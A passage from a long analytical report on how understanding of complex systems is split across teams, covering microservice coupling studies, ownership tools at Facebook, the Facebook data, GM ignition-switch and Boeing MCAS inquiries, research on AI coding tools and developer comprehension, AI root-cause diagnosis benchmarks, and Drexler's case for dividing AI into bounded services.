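Suppose Ben, from the online shop, has written 100 lines for the basket and 100 for payment, in two commits each. The first factor is 100. If Ben alternated between the two services, he switched three times in four commits, so the second factor is $3/6$ and the coupling is 50. If he finished the basket before starting on payment, he switched only once, and the coupling is about 17. A commit that changes both services counts as two switches.

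Li and colleagues studied ARC, an open-source project with 16 services and 61 contributors. They identified three types of key developers, which were those with broad knowledge of the files, those who were nearly alone in knowing certain files, and those who connected different groups. In 12 of the 16 services, the same person ranked first in all three categories. Key developers caused 97.68% of the coupling in the project's history.

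This coupling between services is treated as a problem because Conway's law suggests that services with shared developers will become entangled. For understanding of the system, however, the coupling seems more like a benefit, because the developers who cause it have knowledge that crosses service boundaries, as in partial mirroring.

Knowledge of how services fit together can depend on very few people. In ARC's fourth year, only five developers caused any coupling, and none of them were among the nine who had caused it in the first year. Coupling also fell that year, to about 1% of the project's lifetime total. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of better organization, but it could equally mean that fewer people were keeping track of how the services fit together.

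It is still unclear whether organizational coupling, where the same developers work across services, damages the software. *Microservices Logical Coupling* (Amoroso d'Aragona, 2026) found that services in open-source projects often change together, that this tends to increase over time, and that it goes with more work across services. But the shared work may simply result from services that already depend on each other. *Organizational Coupling as a Leading Indicator of Microservice Architecture Degradation* (Mani, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that spikes in shared work came before signs of architectural decay in Spinnaker, an open-source system for releasing software. The study also tested the reverse direction to guard against a false result. This is better evidence, but it comes from a pilot study of one project, and a planned redesign could produce the same order if developers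 spread out across services before the code changed.

*Organizational Cohesion in Microservice Architectures* (Li and Janes, 2026) examines Spinnaker and six other projects, comparing how much the contributors to a service concentrate on it with how much those services share developers. The correlation was only –0.23, although one would expect a strong negative relationship because people who stick to one service aren't working on others. Using separate six-month periods instead of overlapping ones gave a correlation of +0.26, with far fewer observations. Because the sign of the estimate depends on how the periods are divided, it is no basis for advice.

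Li and Janes's study also shows how easily these measures can mislead. When Spinnaker's developers moved all the services into a single repository, measured concentration dropped sharply and sharing jumped. Moving files does not change anyone's understanding of the system overnight, though developers may have started to work more widely. Li and Janes describe commits as a proxy that leaves out code review, discussion and informal help, which are some of the main ways people learn about services they never edit.

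### The owner on record

A list of owners should at least show whom to ask. Facebook (now Meta) had so many assets that it built a system, Ownesty, to suggest owners for them. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which covered source files, database tables, configurations and several hundred other types of asset. The files alone numbered many millions.

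Ahlgren and colleagues don't report the share of assets whose recorded owner is missing or wrong. They write that standard procedures usually prevent an asset from having no owner. They were more concerned with whether the recorded owner was the most suitable one, and the best choice changes whenever people switch jobs or the company reorganizes.

At Facebook, about 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs reportedly had around 10,000 changes of owner in four months. That would be one job in ten if no job changed hands twice. The figure doesn't show how quickly ownership records normally go out of date, because Facebook was making a special effort to clean them up at the time. Some of the changes would have corrected old mistakes, and others would have followed a real change of responsibility.

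Ownesty learns from logs to suggest owners for assets. Someone who regularly administers a database table, for example, becomes a candidate, and a human can accept or reject the suggestion. Ahlgren and colleagues describe the task as finding the person best placed to understand an asset and look after it. Sometimes no good candidate exists because the best one has just left the team or the company. Even a complete list of owners would then include some people who are still learning about the assets they own.

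An asset at Facebook could have one owner for reviewing code and another for responding to incidents, but the list had no row for interactions between assets.

*Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) examines rented computing resources, such as databases and servers, in one organization that didn't use the standard owner labels at all. To find a responsible person, one may have to trace a label to a group of resources, then to a code repository, then to the proposed changes and their authors, and finally check who still works at the organization. The researchers work for Sola Security, a security company that has an interest in the problem being serious.

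Gilat and colleagues built a set of AI agents to follow such trails and tested it on 100 resources. The system found 92.1% of the known owners, weighted by how closely each was tied to the resource, compared with 54.8% for a general-purpose agent with no prior knowledge of the organization. Owners counted as known only if at least one of the two systems found them and the records confirmed it, so owners that both missed didn't lower either score.

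The organization still had the knowledge of who looked after its resources, but it was scattered across tickets, code history and logs. These records show who worked on a resource, so they can lead an engineer to a person who built a database, but that person may not know which services would fail without it.

### Incidents that pass from team to team

Incidents test how well engineers understand a system, because they have to explain unexpected behavior under pressure. The SNAFUcatchers, a group of engineers and safety researchers from IBM, Etsy, Ohio State University and elsewhere, published a report in 2017 on how people cope with failures in complex software. In it, the safety researcher David Woods claims that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly.

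Uber's 50 services fit well with the claim that a single agent's model of a system rapidly becomes less accurate as the system grows more complex, but the claim is a generalization from cases. The report doesn't measure complexity or test how accurate the engineers' models were, so "rapidly" is a judgment. The claim also covers only single agents. Engineers responding to an incident combine their partial models, so a team may explain a failure that no member could have explained alone, as long as the right people join the call.

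Richard Cook, a physician and safety researcher who contributed to the report, explained that these models go wrong because nobody sees the running software directly. Operators infer what it is doing from dashboards, logs and command lines. Meta's traces support this explanation, since they break off more often on long paths, and an operator who trusted an incomplete trace would picture the system as simpler than it is.

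The same is true of an undivided program, which people can't see running either. But in a service architecture, different teams also tend to watch different dashboards. In the online shop, team C's dashboard would show a flood of requests, while team A's would show only slow orders.

Microsoft has measured more directly how this division slows diagnosis. A customer's program in its cloud may depend on the machine it runs on, remote storage, and both virtual and physical networks, each with its own team. When something fails, somebody has to decide which team should investigate. *Scouts* (Gao et al., 2020) reported that sending an incident to the wrong team can make diagnosis take ten times as long.

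The handovers may not account for all of that delay. An unusual fault is harder to diagnose and to send to the right team, so it would take longer to resolve even if it went to the right team first. A fairer comparison would match incidents of similar difficulty.

*Scouts* proposes a way to route incidents without a model of the whole system. Gao and colleagues thought that the dependencies were too complex for any one team or program to learn. They gave a team a program that predicts only whether an incident belongs to that team. The physical network team's program would have shortened response times for 65% of the misrouted incidents in their data. If enough teams had such programs, incidents could reach the right people without anyone understanding the system better.

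Handovers during incidents are good evidence that knowledge is divided across teams and that engineers often do not know whom to ask. They do not reliably show how common this problem is overall, because incidents are a sample of failures. When an engineer foresees a bad interaction and prevents it, there is no incident and usually no record. A company with many such engineers could therefore look the same as a company with none until the company without them had a serious outage.

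### The missing comparison

These observations don't show that dividing the software caused the difficulty. A single program as large as Uber's 2,200 services combined might be at least as hard to understand. Its engineers might still spend a week looking for the cause of an incident, even if they never had to pass it to another team. Uber abandoned its two large programs partly because their internal boundaries had become poor, which suggests that its engineers didn't fully understand those programs either.

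Researchers could in principle compare service architectures with monoliths, large programs that a company builds and releases as one piece. *Software Coupling Metrics An Industrial Evaluation at Cadmatic* (2026) reports on coupling in two monoliths through code, joint changes and shared developers, so at least some of the measures used for services can also be applied to monoliths. Researchers would still need to add a measure of understanding.

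Meta might be a good place to compare how many people and how much time it takes to explain faults in one large program and in groups of small services. Its main web program grew out of a code base that is older than the service architecture and that Huye and colleagues call "well-engineered". Other software can call this program in 11,359 different ways, while the typical service offers one or two. Researchers could choose faults of similar difficulty from the program and from groups of services. The program and the services would differ in age and purpose, but the company, its tools and many of its engineers would be the same.

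## Case reports: behavior that no team could explain or answer for

Unlike logs and commit histories, inquiries sometimes show what engineers know about a system, because investigators can ask the engineers. In 2022, a court asked two Facebook engineers where the company kept the data it held on one person. Investigators asked similar questions at General Motors and Boeing after fatal crashes.

### Facebook: where one user's data is kept

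Facebook users sued the company after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data from millions of accounts. The plaintiffs wanted to see everything Facebook had collected about them. Facebook listed 149 data systems that might hold such data, then narrowed the list to 55. Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert who settled disputes over evidence, questioned Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, and Steven Elia, a software engineering manager, about these systems. The transcript is an exhibit to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022).

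Elia said each of the 55 systems had a team that was responsible for it and knew it well. Facebook had started with two or three general systems and added specialized ones when the general ones proved too slow or expensive for some products. Other teams could then use the new systems for their own purposes. Over 500 teams had also built thousands of interfaces that programs could use to request data.

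One person's data crossed all these boundaries, often without a label identifying that person. Zarashaw wasn't sure that the photo storage system contained user IDs. To find someone's photos, an engineer would have to get a list of photo identifiers from a different system and look up each one. When Garrie asked who could say which systems held data on a user, Zarashaw replied, "I don't believe there's a single person that exists who could answer that question."

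Elia had used about half a dozen of the 55 systems and didn't recognize most of the others. Engineers had diagrammed the structure of many of the systems, but rarely the data that went through them. Zarashaw said it was much easier to trace data back from a finished product than to start with the data and find everything made from it. Engineers can work backward to explain a result, but predicting the effects of a change requires the harder forward search.

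The fact that no single person knew the answer is weak evidence of a problem. Meta told The Intercept (2022) it was unsurprising that one engineer couldn't say where all user data was stored. Many of the questions were about advertising, which neither witness worked on much. Elia also remarked that even the team responsible for a system might not know all the ways other teams used it. This is more serious, because that team should know the system best.

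In *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022) made public a 2021 memo in which Facebook's privacy engineers had raised the same problem. They compared user data to ink poured into a lake and wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently promise regulators not to use certain data for a certain purpose. A spokesperson told Vice, which published the story, that the memo left out the company's extensive controls. The engineers were also asking for changes, which gave them a reason to stress the problem.

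The court never found out where all of one user's data was. It settled for a sample of 500 tables from Facebook's data warehouse, half chosen by each side, and Garrie found that searching most of the other systems would be too much work for what it might reveal. The testimony is also somewhat less reliable because Facebook benefited from seeming unable to find the data. In its *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the data was spread across a complex system but found that Facebook and its law firm had obstructed the plaintiffs in bad faith, and ordered them to pay $925,078.51. The memo is better evidence in this respect because it was written for colleagues.

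Later work at the company suggests that much of the missing knowledge was obtainable. Meta (2025) describes tools that trace data between systems. The company could build them only after spending years on an inventory of millions of tables, programs and other assets. In one example, the tools trace the religion someone enters in a dating profile. If "Buddhist" appears in both a request and a log, the software records a match. It finds no match if two religions go in and only the number 2 comes out, so a person may have to decide whether the data are related.

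Meta first tried to have every system report its own data flows, but progress was slow. Building the tracing into shared code libraries worked much better. Individual teams had little reason to map paths that ran mostly through other teams' systems, so the company needed people whose job was to follow the data across all the systems.

### General Motors: a switch and an airbag

The lawyer Anton Valukas investigated General Motors' ignition switches and published his findings in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014). GM had divided the work on its small cars mostly by component. One engineer was responsible for the switch, which the supplier Delphi made, and others for the airbags. Committees decided whether to pay for fixes, and lawyers handled claims after crashes.

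The ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which stopped the engine and cut the power assistance for steering and braking. Turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags, because the designers didn't want them to go off in a parked car. This rule was sensible, but it depended on the car being stationary whenever the key was in that position. GM had identified at least 54 frontal crashes, with more than a dozen deaths, in which the airbags may have failed for this reason.

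The switch engineer had approved the part in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. By 2005, several engineers and committees knew that cars were stalling on the road. They treated this as a customer convenience problem because drivers could still steer and brake with more effort, and they rejected fixes partly because of the cost. They did not realize that the airbags would not work in a stalled car. Engineers who later investigated the airbag failures started with the airbags and took years to trace the failures to the switch.

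A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection much sooner. While investigating a fatal crash in 2007, the trooper noticed that the key had been in "accessory", found GM's bulletin to dealers about stalling, and suggested that the switch had kept the airbags from deploying. GM received a copy of the trooper's report that year. The connection was simple enough for one person to grasp, but GM's engineers were responsible for either a switch or an airbag, while the trooper had to explain a crash.

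In 2006, the switch engineer approved a stronger version of the switch without giving it a new part number. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures seemed to stop with newer cars, but the records listed the same switch for older and newer cars. In 2013, an expert working for the family of a driver who had died took the old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM began its recall in February 2014. Colleagues rely on a part number instead of examining the part, much as they rely on an interface, so reusing the old number hid the change from the investigators.

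Valukas concluded, "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." Employees called this the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at somebody else. Valukas described neglect and incompetence, not a conspiracy, but GM had commissioned the report from a law firm that had worked for it before. In a 2015 settlement with the US Justice Department, GM paid $900 million and admitted that it had hidden the defect from its regulator starting in spring 2012. Some employees therefore understood the danger for almost two years while the cars stayed on the road.

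### Boeing: software that nobody assessed as a whole

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the airplane's nose down by moving a surface on the tail. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. It contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019.

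At Boeing, some engineers designed the flight controls, others assessed their safety, and pilots in another group worked on manuals and training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the airplane's certification to Boeing employees. Inside the FAA, one group dealt with engineering and another with what pilots needed to learn.

The dangerous behavior involved a sensor, the software and the pilots. If the sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS could push the nose down again, while the same bad reading set off other alarms in the cockpit. The software's safety depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds, but most pilots had never heard of MCAS.

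Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers. It could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and two kinds of measurement had to agree before it acted. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it. The FAA's technical staff didn't fully understand how much the system had changed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the same division of knowledge inside Boeing, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On the day Boeing approved expanding MCAS to low speeds, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Months later, the pilot was surprised to find MCAS working at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had "unknowingly" misled the regulator. The MAX's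 chief project engineer, who had approved the change, told the committee's investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and did not report it to the agency.

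The two inquiries emphasize different causes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments. This made the system's implications hard to recognize, and nobody had evaluated it as a complete function. The House committee also blamed schedule and cost pressure, weak FAA oversight, and a culture of concealment at Boeing. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, and they were more inclined to look for culprits than the panel, which was asked to improve certification. Both accounts can be true, since a fact is easier to conceal when no one else expects to be told about it.

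### Two failures and many hands

All three cases combine a lack of understanding with a lack of responsibility:

| Case | Failure of understanding | Failure of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Teams didn't know how others used their data systems | Nobody had to follow one user's data through all the systems |
| General Motors | Engineers who knew about the stalls didn't know that the airbags would be off | Committees that knew about the stalls left them for others to fix |
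| Boeing | FAA staff didn't know how powerful MCAS had become | Boeing's FAA representatives knew of the 2012 test but didn't report it |

One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether knowing a missing fact would have changed what people did. If GM's committees had known in 2005 that a stalled car had no airbags, they could hardly have kept calling stalling a matter of convenience. By 2012 some employees did know, and GM still took almost two years to recall the cars. Better communication might have helped the committees in 2005, but not with the later delay.

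Lack of understanding and lack of accountability also need different remedies. A firm can make an executive answerable for everything a product does, but Boeing's chief project engineer had roughly that job and still didn't know a basic fact about MCAS. Knowledge isn't enough either, since the state trooper in the GM case understood the problem but had no power to act on it. Preventing such failures would require the same person, or people in close contact, to have both the knowledge and the authority. Responsibility can still lead to understanding over time, because people who will have to answer for a product have a reason to find out how it works.

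The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing and had little control. He also rejected blaming the whole organization equally, because that ignores the difference between someone who hid a test result and someone who never saw it.

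Thompson argued that each person should be judged by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have been expected to know better. An airbag engineer at GM could reasonably say in 2005 that ignition switches were another group's concern. The excuse is weaker for a manager who drew the boundaries between those groups, because a manager can expect that some facts will be no group's concern.

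The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of software errors, missing safety hardware and poor handling of complaints. Nissenbaum saw many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and selling software while denying liability for it. She proposed strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Courts could then compensate victims without working out which programmer was to blame, and producers would have a reason to look for dangerous interactions themselves.

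The problem of many hands is mostly about who should answer for something after it happens. Diffusion of responsibility, which researchers have also studied in teams of AI agents, is about whether anyone acts beforehand. At GM, the committees' inaction and the later difficulty of blaming any one member probably reinforced each other, because people take fewer risks to fix a problem that nobody will hold against them.

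### Engine makers that know more than they make

The main example in Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt's study of partial mirroring is the jet engine control system, which regulates fuel flow. It used to consist of valves, cams and other mechanical parts, but manufacturers moved to digital electronics, which were largely the specialty of outside suppliers. Engine makers such as Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney outsourced more of the design and production to those suppliers but kept their own experts and continued researching control systems.

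These experts know how the control system works and how it affects the rest of the engine. Suppose a supplier offers a new control computer that can change the fuel flow much faster. The supplier can show that the computer meets its specification, but whether the compressor can tolerate such rapid changes depends on the engine. Only someone who understands both the computer and the compressor would know to check this.

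Brusoni and colleagues gave two reasons why a company would pay for knowledge that seems to duplicate its suppliers'. The technologies in one product develop at different speeds, so a new generation of electronics may arrive while the mechanical design around it has barely changed. The parts may also affect each other in ways that nobody can predict from their specifications. If the technologies changed at an even pace and all the interactions were predictable, the company could buy parts from a catalogue. If neither were true, it might do better to make everything itself. Engine makers are between these two cases, so they buy parts from suppliers but maintain their own knowledge of them.

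This knowledge lets an engine maker write a realistic specification, judge a supplier's design and notice a bad interaction before the engine flies. It also makes the company less dependent on the supplier's account of its own product. Brusoni and colleagues explain well why the arrangement makes sense, but they did not count the failures that such experts had prevented. Much of their evidence concerns which technologies firms worked on and how they dealt with suppliers.

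GM's ignition switch shows why keeping experts on bought parts isn't enough. A supplier made the switch, but a GM engineer was in charge of it, so GM also had expertise in a part it didn't make. That engineer knew the switch was weak, and others knew when airbags turned off, but nobody at GM connected the two facts until years later. An engine maker's experts help it understand the whole product only if their job includes how the parts affect one another.

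### What accidents leave out

The GM and Boeing reports are strong evidence that dividing knowledge across teams can hide a deadly interaction. They show who knew particular facts and what people who lacked those facts did, which would be hard to do in a statistical study of a thousand firms.

As with software incidents, the reports don't show how often this happens, because lawyers collect millions of documents about a switch only after it has failed. Investigators also start out knowing which facts mattered, whereas in 2005 the rule that turned off the airbags was one of thousands of facts about the car.

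Such reports also can't show that a different structure would have done better. If a single Boeing team had designed MCAS, written the manual and assessed the safety of the software, it would have known about the 2016 changes. It would also have faced the same pressure to keep costs down and avoid expensive pilot training, with fewer outsiders to object. The engine makers aren't a fair comparison either, because they build different products under different rules, and Brusoni and colleagues didn't choose them at random. A better comparison would include near misses. If a company recorded each dangerous interaction that its engineers caught before release, who noticed it, and which teams that person knew well, researchers could check whether people who know several teams well catch more of them.

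## Studies of AI coding tools and what developers know of their systems

Engineers learn a system partly by writing its code and reviewing colleagues' changes. AI tools now do a growing share of both, so engineers may be learning less about the systems they are responsible for. The tools can also read far more code and logs than a person can, which might make up for any loss. Studies of these effects measure how much code developers produce, how well people or AI systems find faults, or what people understand, and a good result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the other two.

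### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer per month.

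The developers started using AI at different times. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after, and adjusted for the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if one engineer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while developers who didn't use it went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of about 1.36 (1.5 divided by 1.1).

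Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but in the comparison, developers' own use of AI accounted for only about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026 and may or may not have come from AI. Pull requests also got larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

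Human reviewers couldn't keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn, however, that this measure misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. They didn't measure understanding. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so people may have learned as much from reviewing as before. But the company was making about three times as many changes, so that learning would have covered a smaller part of the system.

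This decline in review may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may have caused it.

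### What programmers know after using AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two small tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about debugging.

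Some developers learned well with AI. Those who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked it only conceptual questions, had average scores of 65% to 86%, depending on how they worked, while those who left most of the coding or debugging to it averaged 24% to 39%. The developers chose how to work, though, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what 54 computer science students knew about their own code. The students built a small browser game with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group's games met more of the requirements, but the group scored much lower on questions about the code. When the students later had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, and it did worse once the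 analysis accounted for its better starting code.

The agent group did worse on every type of question except one of the four, which asked how the game would behave if a given piece of code changed. That type is the closest to predicting system behavior, so the study is better evidence that agents weaken people's memory of their code and its purpose than that they weaken people's ability to predict what it will do. But this was a small test of prediction, since each student got at most three such questions and had the relevant code in view.

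In Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 35 people wrote one short program by hand and another with AI. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third program that the participants had never seen:

| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

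People knew their own code better than unseen code, but using AI reduced that advantage in finding errors by about two-fifths. More than half of those who rated their understanding gave the same rating to both programs they had written, so many may not have noticed a difference.

AI also cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, which saved far more time than the extra half minute spent searching for errors. But the participants looked for the errors in the same session, and each program was a single small function. Someone who repairs a service a year later may lose much more time because they did not write it.

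All three experiments used models that are now far behind the best, and none involved several services or teams. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) came closer by having people use GitHub Copilot on an existing codebase. They worked faster but understood the code no better. One participant said Copilot made it easier to write code "without having to think or understand" which other parts the new code interacted with. A developer who works this way will miss dependencies on other teams' code even if the new code passes its tests.

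The design of the tool also matters. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, which attaches short explanations to code an AI has just written. Programmers using Ivie answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using an ordinary AI chatbot. AI assistance therefore doesn't have to reduce understanding, though the test had no group that worked without AI.

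### Cognitive debt

These experiments tested individuals, but a firm needs enough understanding across a whole team. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Storey builds on Naur's view that programmers' theory of a program matters more than its text. People who write code by hand, even bad code, form some idea of how it works. If they accept code from an AI without doing so, the team can end up with a good program that nobody can safely change.

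Storey's main example is a team of students who used AI to build a product quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain how the parts were supposed to work together or why the team had made certain decisions. The example shows what cognitive debt might look like, but it doesn't show that AI caused it. Uber's engineers had trouble finding their way around its services long before AI wrote much code. Storey accepts that the problem is old but argues that AI makes it grow faster and makes it harder to detect.

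Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners. Many describe a loss of understanding that goes unnoticed while the tests pass, until someone has to change the code or deal with an incident. Some also report that knowledge of the system becomes concentrated in a small group. The review doesn't estimate how common these problems are, and many of the sources were written in response to a post by Storey, so they amount to far fewer than 76 independent observations.

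Storey's remedies include having developers explain code they didn't write. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) also presents a tool for guided tours of a system's code, tests and design decisions. AI suggests stops and flags outdated ones, while people check the connections and write the narrative. Storey warns against also leaving the explanations to AI, because a team could then have excellent documentation that nobody has thought about. Some practitioners reply that a team can reconstruct whatever it needs to know when it needs it. How far AI can reconstruct that knowledge for a large system is partly an empirical question.

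### AI that traces faults across services

The best evidence comes from root cause analysis, the search for the component that started a failure. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 90 failures from eight public collections. Each system received logs, measurements and other records and had to name the faulty component. With a general coding agent that could choose what to examine, the first answer was correct in 87% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The best method without a language model was correct in 38.9%. With a different setup, GPT-6.1 Sol answered in about 45 seconds and was almost as accurate. Bi and colleagues couldn't afford to test Anthropic's best models.

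In one case, a shopping cart program couldn't reach an inventory program. The cart produced errors, but the inventory program only stopped receiving requests. Two diagnosis agents with partly fixed procedures identified the cart as the cause. An agent that could write its own queries found refused connections in the cart's logs, then checked the inventory program's traffic and found it had dropped to zero. In a firm where each team watches only its own dashboard, people might have taken much longer to connect those two facts.

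Scores on other tests are much lower. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), announced on Hugging Face on May 27, 2026, introduced a test of incident diagnosis on which the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%. But *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports only 10.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10.5% for Claude Opus 5 on a third test.

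| Test | Best reported score | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | 88.9% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | The faulty component, in first place |
| Artificial Analysis | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | All contributing components, with few wrong ones |
| *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* | 10.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Everything the question asks for, such as component, fault type and time |

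The third test gave every model the same prepared summary of the data, so the models couldn't look for more evidence. Bi and colleagues had also screened 542 failures and rejected 194, some because the records contained no trace of the fault. Low scores elsewhere may partly come from cases that nobody could solve with the data provided.

Companies already use such systems on real incidents. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Diviner, a system at Meta that found the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations and gave a useful direction in 60%. Its success depends partly on what Meta's engineers already understand, because it relies on past incidents that people have reviewed and on the expertise of service owners, who must approve changes to what it has learned.

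Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that a team at Amazon had an agent diagnose an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. It finished in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call only had to read the result and decide what to do. The agent narrowed the cause to either a software bug or a change in capacity, which was helpful but not a full explanation. The account appears on the blog of the product that ran the agent, so the example is probably flattering. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more cautious in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, finding AI superb at reading logs but still weak at telling causes from coincidences.

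These systems could greatly shorten a search like the one through 50 services at Uber. But they all start from a failure that has already happened, so they are evidence about explaining behavior, not predicting it. Most of the test cases also have a single faulty component, while the online shop's nine requests result from two retry settings combined, with no single component at fault.

### Knowledge on request

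An engineer at the shop could ask an AI agent with access to all four programs what would happen if the basket made a fourth attempt. The agent could read both retry settings and work out how many extra requests would go to delivery. If the answer is reliable and the engineer can follow it, it seems reasonable to say that the shop understands this behavior, since engineers often look things up and aren't expected to memorize every setting.

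But team A has no reason to ask, because its interface with payment includes nothing about delivery. A person who looks at several parts of a system together may notice a problem without being asked, as the state trooper did with GM's ignition switch. An AI that only answered questions would not have helped GM's engineers until they suspected a connection.

An alarm can prompt the question, as it did at Amazon, but only if someone has decided what should set it off. In the chain of stores, no service broke a rule, so the second truck might not have set off an alarm. An agent that noticed the truck would still need to know whether the firm wanted it.

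A firm could instead have an agent check every change for effects on other services. The company that He and colleagues studied already had AI review most of its pull requests, so this would not be a large step. But separating real warnings from false ones would be difficult. Suppose a firm makes 2,000 changes a week and ten of them create a dangerous interaction. An agent that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless changes would produce about 109 warnings, of which 100 would be false. More AI could help pick out the nine real ones, but whoever makes the final decision has to recognize when something is wrong and why, which is the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

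## The argument for dividing AI into services

AI can itself be the system that people divide into parts. Much research on AI safety has assumed a single general agent that could do nearly any task and would pursue its own long-term goals. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers could get the same abilities from many separate AI services, each with a bounded task.

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. One of Drexler's main examples is translation. A superb translation system would need to know a lot about history, psychology and engineering, but its job would be to turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler argued that strong optimization for such a task would remove unrelated abilities, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers.

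The collection becomes general because one of its services builds new ones. If no existing service can design a bridge, the development service makes one that can, perhaps by combining several others. Drexler expected this ability to grow gradually out of automated AI research, which would leave little practical reason to build a general agent.

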